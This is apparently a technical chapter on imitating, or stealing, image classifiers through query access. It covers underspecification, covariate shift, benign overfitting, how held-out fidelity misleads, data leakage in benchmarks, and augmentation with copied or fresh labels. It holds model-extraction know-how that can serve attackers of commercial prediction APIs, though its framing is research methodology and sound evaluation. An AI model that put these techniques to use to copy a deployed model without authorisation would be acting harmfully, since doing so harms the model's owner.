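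Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the input space grows, even when a small class fits the deployment inputs and there are strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate. However, most of those samples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which require no queries. An imitator can also use unlabelled inputs to estimate the divergence, by training a classifier to tell the queried inputs from the deployment inputs. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence.

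### Many functions fit the same answers

A substitute model can match the target classifier on every query and still go wrong on other inputs, because the target's answers do not determine what it does there. Textbooks often attribute overfitting to noise, such as random mistakes by the people who labelled the training images, which a model learns if it fits every label. A target classifier, however, usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, so each answer is correct about the target and the substitute has no noise to fit, unless the service adds some.

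A form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled out in 1,024 ways. If an imitator queries 100 of these, and the target accepts or rejects each, $2^{924}$ different functions match all 100 decisions. Half of these functions accept any given form the imitator did not query, and half reject it.

The target's mistakes are a partial exception to the claim about noise. Oliynyk and colleagues found that the randomness of training affects fidelity mainly on inputs that the target gets wrong. If the target calls a particular cat a dog, it does so every time, but a substitute that has learned what cats look like can't easily distinguish that answer from a labelling error.

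D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same problem in models that learn from true labels. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In their simplest example, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate $\beta - 1/D_{\text{inf}}$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D_{\text{inf}}$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of values fit them equally well. Two such pairs gave forecasts of the epidemic's peak that differed by orders of magnitude.

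They also trained 50 copies of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Each copy classified about 75.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across copies. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of those images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Part of the increase comes from the choice of classes, since two copies already differed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images in the classes that ObjectNet shares. The copies were also right on only 26% of ObjectNet images, and models that are mostly wrong have many ways to differ. Still, a developer could not have used the ImageNet scores to choose a copy for ObjectNet. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that minimising error on one distribution does not, by definition,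 determine performance on others.

### A rule and its shortcut

Underdetermination does not require a large network. Suppose a lender's system approves applicants who have a steady income and ignores everything else. An auditor tries to reconstruct it from past decisions, and in those records every applicant with a steady income also owns a home, while nobody else does. Four rules fit the records perfectly:

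| Steady income | Owns a home | In the records? | Income (the target) | Home | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Yes | No | No | Approve | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | Reject | Approve | Reject | Approve |

If all four kinds of applicant are equally common at deployment, the home rule disagrees with the target on 50% of them, and the "both" and "either" rules each disagree on 25%. Even a million more records of the same kind would not help the auditor choose among the rules, but two queries, one for each missing kind of applicant, would show which rule matches the target.

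The rule a substitute learns can depend on something as arbitrary as the scale used to code a feature. Suppose the substitute is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, both weights start at zero, and approvals and rejections are equally common. Because the two features are always equal in the records, every training step changes both weights by the same amount. For an applicant with only one of the two, the weighted features cancel and the substitute gives a 50% chance of approval. If the records code home ownership as ±2 instead, its weight grows twice as fast and multiplies a number twice as large, so home ownership determines whether the substitute approves such an applicant.

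*Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on real photographs. The target was CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, and the substitute was a small pretrained network that learned from the target's full scores. In one experiment the models labelled celebrity photographs as male or female. The training images were 250 photographs of young, blond women and 250 of older men who were not blond. The test images covered every combination of sex, age and hair colour. The substitute and target disagreed on 2,351 test images, 96% of which showed combinations missing from the training images.

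In the other experiment, the models separated waterbirds from landbirds, and the training images showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The opposite combinations made up half of the test set but 94% of the 828 disagreements, so the substitute disagreed with the target about 16 times as often on them as on the familiar ones. The substitute's accuracy on its worst combination was 13%, while the target's worst was 93.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the substitute had evidently learned to rely on the background. Neither pretraining nor the target's full scores prevented this.

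### Can a large network overfit harmlessly?

One objection to this argument is that large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still do well on new inputs. Theorists call this benign overfitting. In a related pattern, double descent, test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the data, then falls again as the model gets bigger. If the same holds for substitutes, one with millions of parameters trained on only a thousand queries might also do well on new inputs.

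The exact conditions are best known for linear models. When there are more features than examples, many linear models fit the data exactly, and theorists study the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, restate the conditions under which its overfitting is benign. Let $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the training inputs along their principal directions, and let $k^*$ be the number of strong directions. A sufficient condition is that, as $n$ grows,

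$$\frac{\sum_i v_i}{n v_1}\to 0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to 0,\qquad\text{where } R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}v_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}v_i^2}$$

$R_k$ is roughly the number of weak directions that share the remaining variance. So the inputs need far fewer strong directions than there are examples, and far more weak ones. The model learns the signal along the strong directions and spreads the noise over the weak ones, where a new input has too little in common with the training inputs for the noise to affect predictions much.

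Few-query imitation meets some of these premises. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so with 1,000 queries there are more features than examples, and the target's answers contain no noise. But with so few queries, it is doubtful that the strong directions are far fewer than the queries. SimpleNet's fidelity after 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries was only about 50%, even on test images from the same collection, so its overfitting was not benign there.

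The larger problem is that the classical result assumes that training and test inputs have the same distribution, so it covers the sampling gap but not the shift gap. Mallinar and colleagues extended the analysis to shifted inputs. Even without noise, their error bound includes a term proportional to $\sum_{i>k}\tilde v_i\theta_i^2$, where $\theta_i$ is the target's weight along direction $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ is the variance along it at deployment. The substitute hardly learns the parts of the target's rule that lie along weak directions, and the resulting error grows with the deployment variance there. In the lending example, the records do not vary along the direction "income minus home ownership", so the smallest-weights model gives each feature a weight of ½, while the target's weights are 1 and 0.

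Some shifts are harmless, and some even help. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, proved that benign overfitting still occurs when the deployment inputs vary no more in total along the weak directions than the training inputs did, and the shift along the strong directions is moderate. If the deployment inputs vary much more along the weak directions, the error of a standard method can fall only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples instead of 10 times. Mallinar and colleagues found both helpful and harmful shifts in real images. Linear models that fit their training data exactly did better on blurred test images than on clean ones, and worse on images with added noise.

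A model that performs well on $Q$ can also have a large, unpredictable error elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with random first-layer weights and enough neurons to fit their data exactly. Two networks with different random weights had the same error on the training distribution, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly tripled it and barely affected the other's.

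### Does a skewed sample bias the fit?

A result from statistics seems to contradict the argument more directly. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proves that ordinary training on the skewed sample is asymptotically optimal if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and answers. In that case, the imitator would not need to correct for the skew.

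Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the reason in a few lines. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. For every input $x$, when the answers follow $p_{\theta^*}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0$$

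The true parameters have the lowest expected loss at every input, so they also have the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs, skewed or not. The same holds for a target that returns only labels, since the true parameters reproduce those labels exactly.

The derivation shows that the target is a best fit on $Q$, but it may not be the only one. In the lending example all four rules have zero disagreement on the records, and three of them are wrong at deployment. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, state what else is necessary. They assume that the training loss has a single minimum, that the Fisher information under $Q$ is invertible, and that $n$ exceeds a threshold. Fisher information measures how sharply the answers pin down each combination of parameters. With $\mathcal{I}_Q$ and $\mathcal{I}_D$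 for its values under the two distributions and $p$ for the number of parameters, the extra loss at deployment is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, at most

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_D\,\mathcal{I}_Q^{-1}\big)\,\log(p/\delta)}{n}$$

for some constant $c$. They also prove that no other method can improve on ordinary training by more than a constant factor in this setting. Skewed queries still have a price, which the trace measures.

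For a linear regression on the two lending features with noisy answers, the trace is $1/(2-2q)+1/(2q)$, where $q$ is the share of queried applicants who have exactly one of steady income and a home. This assumes the features are independent at deployment. The trace equals 2 when $q$ is 50% and 50.5 when $q$ is 1%, so the skewed queries require about 25 times as many answers for the same guarantee. When $q$ is 0, $\mathcal{I}_Q$ has no inverse and the theorem does not apply.

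Few-query imitation may roughly satisfy the assumption of correct specification, because an imitator can choose a large model, and Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to come close. The other assumptions are much harder to meet. A network with more parameters than queries generally has many settings that fit every answer, so its loss has no single minimum. The thresholds on $n$ can also be enormous. For logistic regression, the paper's threshold grows as the fourth power of the number of features, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit that power is about 380 billion. Ge and colleagues say the threshold may not be tight.

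An imitator cannot rely on both this result and benign overfitting, because benign overfitting in the linear theory needs more parameters than examples, and a single minimum rules that out.

If no model in the substitute's class matches the target, a skewed sample can bias the fit even with unlimited queries. Shimodaira corrects for this by weighting each example by the density ratio $D(x)/Q(x)$. With 1,000 road sign queries, each of the 20 night photographs would get a weight of 15 and each of the 980 daytime ones about 0.71, so the night photographs would carry 30% of the total weight, as they do at deployment. The substitute would still have only 20 answers from which to learn about night photographs. The weights may have no effect on a network that can fit every answer, because a loss of zero remains zero under any positive weights. Tang and colleagues cite a proof that in such overparameterised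 models gradient descent reaches the same solution with or without the weights.

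## What held-out accuracy reveals and what it hides

An imitator can test a substitute by setting aside some of the queries before training, then measuring how often the substitute matches the target on them. These held-out queries are a validation set if the imitator uses them to choose training settings, and a test set if they are used only for a final measurement. The difference between the substitute's scores on the training and held-out queries estimates the sampling gap but not the shift gap, because both groups of queries come from the query distribution $Q$.

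Within that limit, held-out queries are very useful. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) trained substitutes on 100 MNIST digits, ten of each. With the fixed training settings of Papernot and colleagues, the substitutes scored 40.0% for agreement with the target on test digits. Juuti and colleagues then tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled images into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. It needs no extra queries. When they tried 30 combinations of settings this way and also switched off random neurons during training, the score rose to 82.9%. For traffic signs, with 430 seed images, it rose from 4.8% to 32.0%. The comparison does not separate the effect of tuning from that of switching off neurons.

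These scores are macro-averaged F-scores, which are averaged over classes so that rare signs count as much as common ones. The score for each class is twice the number of images that both models put in the class, divided by the number the target puts there plus the number the substitute puts there. A substitute that labelled every digit "1" would agree with the target on about 10% of the images but score about 1.8%.

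### Validation and test fidelity for three image sources

In their experiments with five query budgets, Oliynyk and colleagues also measured how misleading the imitator's own validation set can be by comparing fidelity on the 5,000 held-out images from each source with fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test images, which represent the deployment distribution. The table gives both figures for a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute and randomly chosen queries. For CIFAR-10 queries it gives only test fidelity, because the researchers describe the two scores only as very similar.

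| Target | Queries | Generated, validation | Generated, test | CINIC-10, validation | CINIC-10, test | CIFAR-10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 1,000 | 88.7% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| | 5,000 | 89.8% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 79.4% | 87.4% |
| | 10,000 | 89.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| | 20,000 | 90.2% | 76.4% | 74.0% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| | 45,000 | 90.8% | 78.8% | 76.0% | 87.8% | 91.7% |
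| ResNet-34, from scratch | 1,000 | 91.2% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| | 5,000 | 92.2% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| | 10,000 | 92.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| | 20,000 | 92.8% | 76.2% | 75.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| | 45,000 | 92.9% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 1,000 | 95.5% | 67.1% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| | 5,000 | 96.5% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 88.9% |
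| | 10,000 | 97.1% | 70.6% | 80.7% | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| | 20,000 | 97.1% | 69.2% | 81.8% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| | 45,000 | 97.5% | 74.0% | 83.5% | 91.8% | 95.4% |

With generated images, validation fidelity exceeds test fidelity in every row, by 12 to 28 points. After 45,000 queries to the pretrained target, the substitute agrees with it on 97.5% of validation images and 74.0% of test images. The shift gap accounts for 23.5 points of the 26.0% disagreement on test images, and the fitting error and sampling gap together account for the other 2.5.

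Generating more queries helped little against this target. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, validation fidelity rose by 0.6 points while test fidelity fell by 3.0. With 10,000 test images, the fall is too large to be explained by which images were chosen. Random variation in training could still explain it, since each figure comes from a single trained substitute. A ResNet-34 substitute trained on the same kind of images improved at every step, from 66.5% to 76.4%.

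An imitator who relied on validation scores for generated images would also misjudge which target was easiest to copy. At 45,000 queries, the pretrained target has the highest validation fidelity but the lowest test fidelity, and the reverse is true for SimpleNet.

With CINIC-10 images the error reverses, and validation fidelity is lower than test fidelity in every row, by 1 to 12 points. At 45,000 queries against the pretrained target, it is 83.5%, compared with 91.8% on the test images, a shift gap of about −8 points. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) reports that CINIC-10 images are noisier than those in CIFAR-10, often off-centre and less typical of their class, with cows and goats among the deer.

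Of the three image sources, CIFAR-10 gave the highest test fidelity at equal budgets and generated images the lowest, in all 15 rows. For every target, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave higher test fidelity than 45,000 generated ones. But with 45,000 queries against the pretrained target, generated images had the highest validation fidelity, so an imitator using that measure to choose a source would pick the one with the lowest test fidelity.

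Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that imitators whose data is simpler than the target's training data tend to overestimate their success, and those with more complex data tend to underestimate it. Three image sources are thin evidence for a general rule. An imitator without deployment inputs also cannot tell whether it is overestimating or underestimating its success, though the validation scores provide a hint. With generated images, the validation score was 95.5% after 1,000 queries and only two points higher after 45,000. This suggests that the held-out images are easy, though the deployment task might be easy too.

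### CIFAR-10 images inside CINIC-10

Overlap between CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10 may explain much of the CINIC-10 result. Darlow and colleagues built CINIC-10 by adding 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs to all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They split it into training, validation and test sets of 90,000 images, each including 20,000 from CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues do not report removing the CIFAR-10 images. If they left them in and sampled at random, about two ninths of their CINIC-10 queries were CIFAR-10 images.

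For the pretrained target and the ResNet-18 substitute, that many CIFAR-10 images would account for nearly all of the fidelity:

| CINIC-10 queries | Expected CIFAR-10 images among them | Test fidelity | Test fidelity with CIFAR-10 queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,111 | 84.1% | 82.7% (1,000 queries) |
| 20,000 | 4,444 | 89.1% | 88.9% (5,000 queries) |
| 45,000 | 10,000 | 91.8% | 92.3% (10,000 queries) |

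For the other two targets, the corresponding figures differ by at most about two points. This would also explain why imitation needed about four times as many CINIC-10 images as CIFAR-10 images. The pattern does not hold for the SimpleNet substitute, which was not pretrained. It reached 61.8% with 5,000 CINIC-10 queries and 48.2% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, so the ImageNet photographs evidently helped it. The pretrained substitutes had already learned from ImageNet, so the photographs may have helped them less.

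CINIC-10's file names record each image's source, so a researcher could settle the question by repeating the experiment with only the ImageNet images. CINIC-10's test split contains all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so an imitator who drew queries from it would train on the images meant for the final measurement.

### Agreement on random inputs

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* measured agreement both on held-out data and on inputs drawn uniformly at random from the input space, where 10,000 inputs were enough for a stable estimate. For small models, the two measures gave similar results. One target was a network with 2,225 parameters, trained on census records. After 1,112 queries, the substitute agreed with it on 98.2% of the test records and 94.3% of the random inputs. After 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, both figures were above 99.9%. With each query returning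 five scores, that was enough data to determine this network's behaviour almost completely.

For larger networks, the two measures can rank methods differently. Juuti and colleagues applied a method from the same paper to a digit classifier with 486,011 parameters. The method uses no natural images. A quarter of its queries are random inputs, and the rest are artificial inputs near the substitute's class boundaries. After 102,400 queries, it had the highest agreement on random inputs of the methods compared, but it scored only 6.3% on real test digits. For traffic signs, its test score was 0.2%. The method of Papernot and colleagues, which starts from real digits, scored 95.1% on the test digits with the same number of queries. Random pixels almost never look like a digit, so a substitute can reproduce the target's answers on noise and still fail to reproduce most of its answers on handwritten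 digits.

A substitute can also agree with its target on most ordinary test images but far less often on other inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes for a classifier of clothing pictures, the substitutes agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarially altered ones and 60.2% of random inputs.

### Thirty photographs of one sign

Near-duplicate images can hide even the sampling gap. The traffic sign collection GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from different distances and angles. If one of them is a seed image and another is a test image, the substitute has been trained on a near copy of the test image, so test accuracy partly measures memorization.

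Papernot and colleagues took their seed images from the GTSRB test set. Their substitutes reached 71.4% accuracy with 1,000 seeds and 60.1% with 500. Juuti and colleagues point out that this procedure allowed photographs of the same sign to appear in both the seeds and the remaining images. If every sign appears 30 times, the 12,630 photographs in the test set show only 421 signs. With 1,000 randomly chosen seeds, about 91% of the remaining images would then show a sign that also appears in the seeds. With 500 seeds, about 69% would.

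Juuti and colleagues kept all photographs of a sign in the same split. With 50 seeds per class, or 2,150 in total, their substitutes scored only 47% for agreement on the test set. Leakage may not explain the whole difference from the 71.4% that Papernot and colleagues reported, because Papernot and colleagues also queried altered copies of their seeds and measured accuracy instead of an F-score. In addition, Juuti and colleagues drew their seeds from a pool of 2,580 photographs. At 30 photographs per sign, that pool would show just 86 signs, or two per class, so many of the queries may have been redundant.

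Cross-validation has the same weakness. If photographs of one sign end up in both the training parts and the part held out for testing, the scores will favour settings that lead the model to memorise. Keeping all photographs of a sign in the same part avoids this.

### Sampling error

Test fidelity is an estimate from a finite sample. If substitute and target agree on a share $\hat f$ of $m$ independent test inputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

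$$\hat f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m}}$$

For an observed fidelity of 95% on 1,000 inputs, the margin of error is 1.35 points, so the true value plausibly lies between 93.65% and 96.35%. With 10,000 inputs, the margin is 0.43 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

The formula fails when the two models agree on every test input, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the 95% upper limit on disagreement is about $3/m$. A substitute that matches its target on 10,000 random inputs could still disagree with it on 0.03% of the input space.

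Repeated photographs of the same sign widen the margin of error. At 95% fidelity, the margin would be 0.4 percentage points for 12,630 independent photographs. It rises to 2.1 points if the photographs show only 421 signs and the substitute agrees with the target on either all or none of each sign's photographs.

When two substitutes are tested on the same inputs, only the inputs where exactly one of them agrees with the target affect the comparison. Suppose A agrees with the target on 950 of 1,000 inputs and B on 940. If A alone agrees on 15 inputs and B alone on 5, the difference is 1.0 point with a margin of error of 0.9, so A is probably the better copy. If those counts are 40 and 30, the difference is still 1.0 point but the margin is 1.6, so the test can't show which is better.

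These margins leave out two other sources of error. First, training the same substitute again gives a different result. Researchers can measure this variation only by repeating the training, as Juuti and colleagues did with ten separate seed sets for MNIST. Second, choosing settings by validation score inflates that score. With 5,000 images and a true fidelity of 97.5%, picking the best of ten equally good settings adds about 0.3 points if their errors are independent, which is far too little to explain the 23.5-point gap for generated images.

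### Test labels cost queries too

Researchers who train their own target models can label as many test images as they like, but an imitator uses one query for each label. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counting validation labels in the query budget. The budgets in *Attackers Can Do Better* leave out the 5,000 validation images. An imitator who trained a substitute on 1,000 queries and measured its fidelity on all 5,000 images would need 6,000 queries in total.

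An imitator can reserve some queries for testing without hurting the substitute much. Interpolation between the measured query budgets for the pretrained target and CIFAR-10 images suggests that an imitator with 5,000 queries would lose one or two points of fidelity by reserving 1,000 of them.

An imitator who knows how the deployment inputs differ from the queries can also correct the held-out estimate. In the road sign example, weighting the day and night results by their deployment shares lowers the estimate from about 95% to 85.2%. But only about 20 of the 1,000 held-out photographs were taken at night, so the margin of error is 6.5 points. Testing on 1,000 photographs from the deployment distribution would reduce it to 2.2 points with the same number of queries.

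### Which test sets to report

A sound report of an imitation experiment gives fidelity on at least two test sets. The first is a set of held-out inputs from the query source, which shows whether the substitute has overfitted its queries. The second is a sample from the stated deployment distribution. Oliynyk and colleagues advise leaving a dataset's standard test set, if it has one, unmodified so that results remain comparable. They also advise checking the imitator's data for overlap with the target's training and test data.

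The choice of other test sets depends on what the substitute is for. Someone who creates adversarial examples needs to test it on altered images. An auditor needs separate figures for each group of applicants, with enough cases in the smallest group for a reliable estimate. Random inputs help test a claim that the substitute matches the target across the whole input space.

Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's own accuracy. *Attackers Can Do Better* reviews 44 papers, 26 of which report only accuracy. From those 26, a reader can at best work out a range for how often the substitute and target agree.

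## Transforming the inputs already collected

An imitator who has used up the query budget can still enlarge the training set by transforming the images already collected, commonly by cropping them, mirroring them, shifting them a few pixels, altering their colours or mixing them with other images. Developers who train on true labels do this routinely, because a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. An imitator, however, needs to know what the target would output for the mirrored photograph, which may not be "cat".

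### Copied labels and fresh labels

A transformed image can be given a *copied label*, which is the target's answer to the original image, or a *fresh label*, which is the target's answer to the transformed image. A copied label requires no further query but is right only if the transformation leaves the target's answer unchanged, while a fresh label requires one query and is right for any transformation. Juuti and colleagues, for example, used fresh labels when they made random colour changes to images of traffic signs.

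Copying an image's label to a shifted, rotated or cropped version assumes that the classifier's output should stay the same. Jagielski and colleagues treat this assumption as part of what an imitator knows about the task. But some transformations change the true class. Mirroring a "keep left" sign makes it a "keep right" sign, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Even when the true class stays the same, the target classifier may change its answer because it makes mistakes.

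Suppose an imitator queries the target on 500 images, then makes nine transformed versions of each and gives them the original's label. If the target would classify 8% of these 4,500 versions differently from their originals, 360 of the copied labels are wrong. Querying the target on every version would avoid these errors but raise the total from 500 queries to 5,000.

A copied label can differ from the target's answer on a transformed image and still give the image's true class. Suppose the target labelled 450 of the 500 originals correctly and no transformation changes the true class. Then 4,050 of the 4,500 copied labels are correct. Suppose also that, of the 360 transformed images on which the target's answer changes, 300 go from right to wrong, 30 from wrong to right and 30 from one wrong class to another. The target then classifies 3,780 of the transformed images correctly.

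| Labels for the 4,500 images | True | Match the target | Extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 90% | 92% | 0 |
| Fresh | 84% | 100% | 4,500 |

A substitute that learned the copied labels perfectly would be six points more accurate than the target on these images, but would disagree with it on 8% of them. That suits someone stealing the model, but an auditor studying the substitute might miss an important fault in the target, that it changes its answer when an irrelevant detail changes.

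Copied labels can still raise fidelity when queries are few. SimpleNet agreed with its targets on only about half of the test images after 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, so the benefit of many more training images may outweigh the harm from some false labels. That harm matters more for a substitute that already agrees with its target on 96% of inputs, and making more copies does not reduce it.

### Averaging over transformations

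The usual argument for augmentation is that it reduces variance. Let $h(x)$ be the substitute's loss on input $x$, measured against the target's answer. Training minimises the average of $h$ over the queries, which is a noisy estimate of its mean over the whole query distribution. A noisier estimate is likely to produce a larger sampling gap.

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) studies transformations that form a group, meaning that each can be undone and any two in a row amount to another one in the set. Leaving an image alone and mirroring it form a group of two. The images that a group can produce from one starting image are its orbit. The variance of the loss has a part between orbits and a part within them:

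$$\mathrm{Var}[h(X)]=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid\text{orbit}]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}[h(X)\mid\text{orbit}]\big)$$

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains that averaging the loss over each orbit leaves the mean unchanged and removes the variance within orbits, provided the transformed inputs have the same distribution as the originals. Suppose two photographs and their mirror images are all equally common. The losses are 0.2 and 0.6 for the first photograph and its mirror image, and 1.0 and 1.4 for the second pair. The four losses have a variance of 0.20. The pair averages, 0.4 and 1.2, have a variance of 0.16, so averaging removes a fifth of the variance.

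With fresh labels, this works as long as the inputs have the required symmetry. Mirrored animal photographs are about as common as the originals, but upside-down ones are not. With copied labels, the target's answers must also have that symmetry, or the average converges to a loss measured against partly false labels. The argument is only approximate for crops and many colour changes, because they cannot be undone.

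By the same numbers, querying new photographs is better than querying mirror images of old ones. If an imitator queries $n$ photographs and their mirror images, the variance of the average loss is $0.16/n$. With $2n$ different photographs, it is $0.20/(2n)$, or $0.10/n$. Transformed images are most useful when the imitator has run out of natural ones, or when the transformation produces a kind of input that the collection lacks.

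### Vicinal risk and mixup

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, gave a more general account that does not need a group. Ordinary training looks only at the $n$ training points. Their method replaces each point with a distribution $\nu$ over inputs and labels in its vicinity, draws $m$ examples from these distributions, and minimises the average loss on them:

$$P_\nu(\tilde x,\tilde y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nu(\tilde x,\tilde y\mid x_i,y_i),\qquad R_\nu(s)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(s(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)$$

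One choice of $\nu$ adds random noise to $x_i$ and copies its label, so $\tilde y=y_i$. Setting $\tilde y=t(\tilde x)$ instead gives a fresh label.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed a vicinity that spans pairs of training examples. Their method blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

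A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. With $\alpha=1$, every proportion is equally likely, while a small $\alpha$ keeps most blends close to one of the originals. On CIFAR-10, with true labels, mixup reduced the test error of an 18-layer ResNet from 5.6% to 4.2%. Mixup can also be too strong. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 helped but large values led to underfitting, and a small speech network did worse with mixup than without it.

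Mixup also makes false labels harder to memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Without mixup, a network learned nearly all the random labels and had a test error of 16.6%. With strong mixup, it learned few of them and its error was 6.4%. Mixup might therefore protect a substitute from false copied labels. But it might also keep the substitute from learning the target's mistakes, which would raise accuracy and lower fidelity. The experiment does not show whether this would happen, because a target's mistakes are more regular than random labels.

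When an imitator blends the target's answers to two images, the result is a kind of copied label. It assumes that the target responds to a blended image with the same blend of scores. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, measure how far this is from true. With $T$ for the target's scores, their gap is

$$\mathcal{L}_{NL}(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\lambda T(x_i)+(1-\lambda)T(x_j)\,\big\|\,T(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

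KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of scores differ and is zero only when they are equal. Medina and colleagues queried teachers on blended images, which the teachers had not been trained on. They conclude that the outputs reflected the teachers' confusion about such images more than useful similarity between classes. Students trained on these outputs and on blended true labels were still more accurate and much less overconfident than the baseline. They also responded more linearly to blends than their teachers did, so they did not simply copy the teachers between the training images.

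The copied-label assumption looks even worse for CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and blends the labels by area. *What Makes a "Good" Data Augmentation in Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Lohit and colleagues, 2020) found that a teacher's answers disagreed with these labels on 52.1% of the CutMix images made from ImageNet. In one image, a pasted cab completely hid a beetle, and the teacher answered "cab". CutMix computes its labels from the dataset's true ones, so some of the disagreement may come from mistakes the teacher also makes on unmixed images.

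### Function matching

An owner who distils a model can get a fresh label for every distorted image. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, tested how much this helps. Their teacher was a 152-layer ResNet of double width and their student a 50-layer ResNet. They compared several arrangements:

- With a fixed teacher, they computed the teacher's answer to each image once and reused it for the student's random crops. These are copied labels.
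- With independent views, teacher and student saw different random crops of the same image.
- With consistent teaching, both saw the same crop.
- With function matching, both saw the same crop after mixup had blended it with another image, in proportions drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

In the last two arrangements, the teacher's output is a valid target however distorted the image is, because the student only has to learn what the teacher computes from the image, not what the image shows. Beyer and colleagues could therefore use distortions that would make the original label no longer fit the image.

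The table gives the students' accuracy on ImageNet by the number of epochs, or passes through the training images. The teacher's accuracy was 83.0%.

| Arrangement | 30 epochs | 90 epochs | 1,200 epochs | 9,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Consistent teaching | 75.0% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| Function matching | 73.9% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

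The student with the fixed teacher eventually overfits, and its accuracy falls. Function matching needs long training before it outperforms consistent teaching. On a flower dataset with only 1,020 training images, one version of the fixed teacher averaged its answers over 1,000 crops of each image, but its student's accuracy still levelled off below that of students that were given the same view of each image as the teacher.

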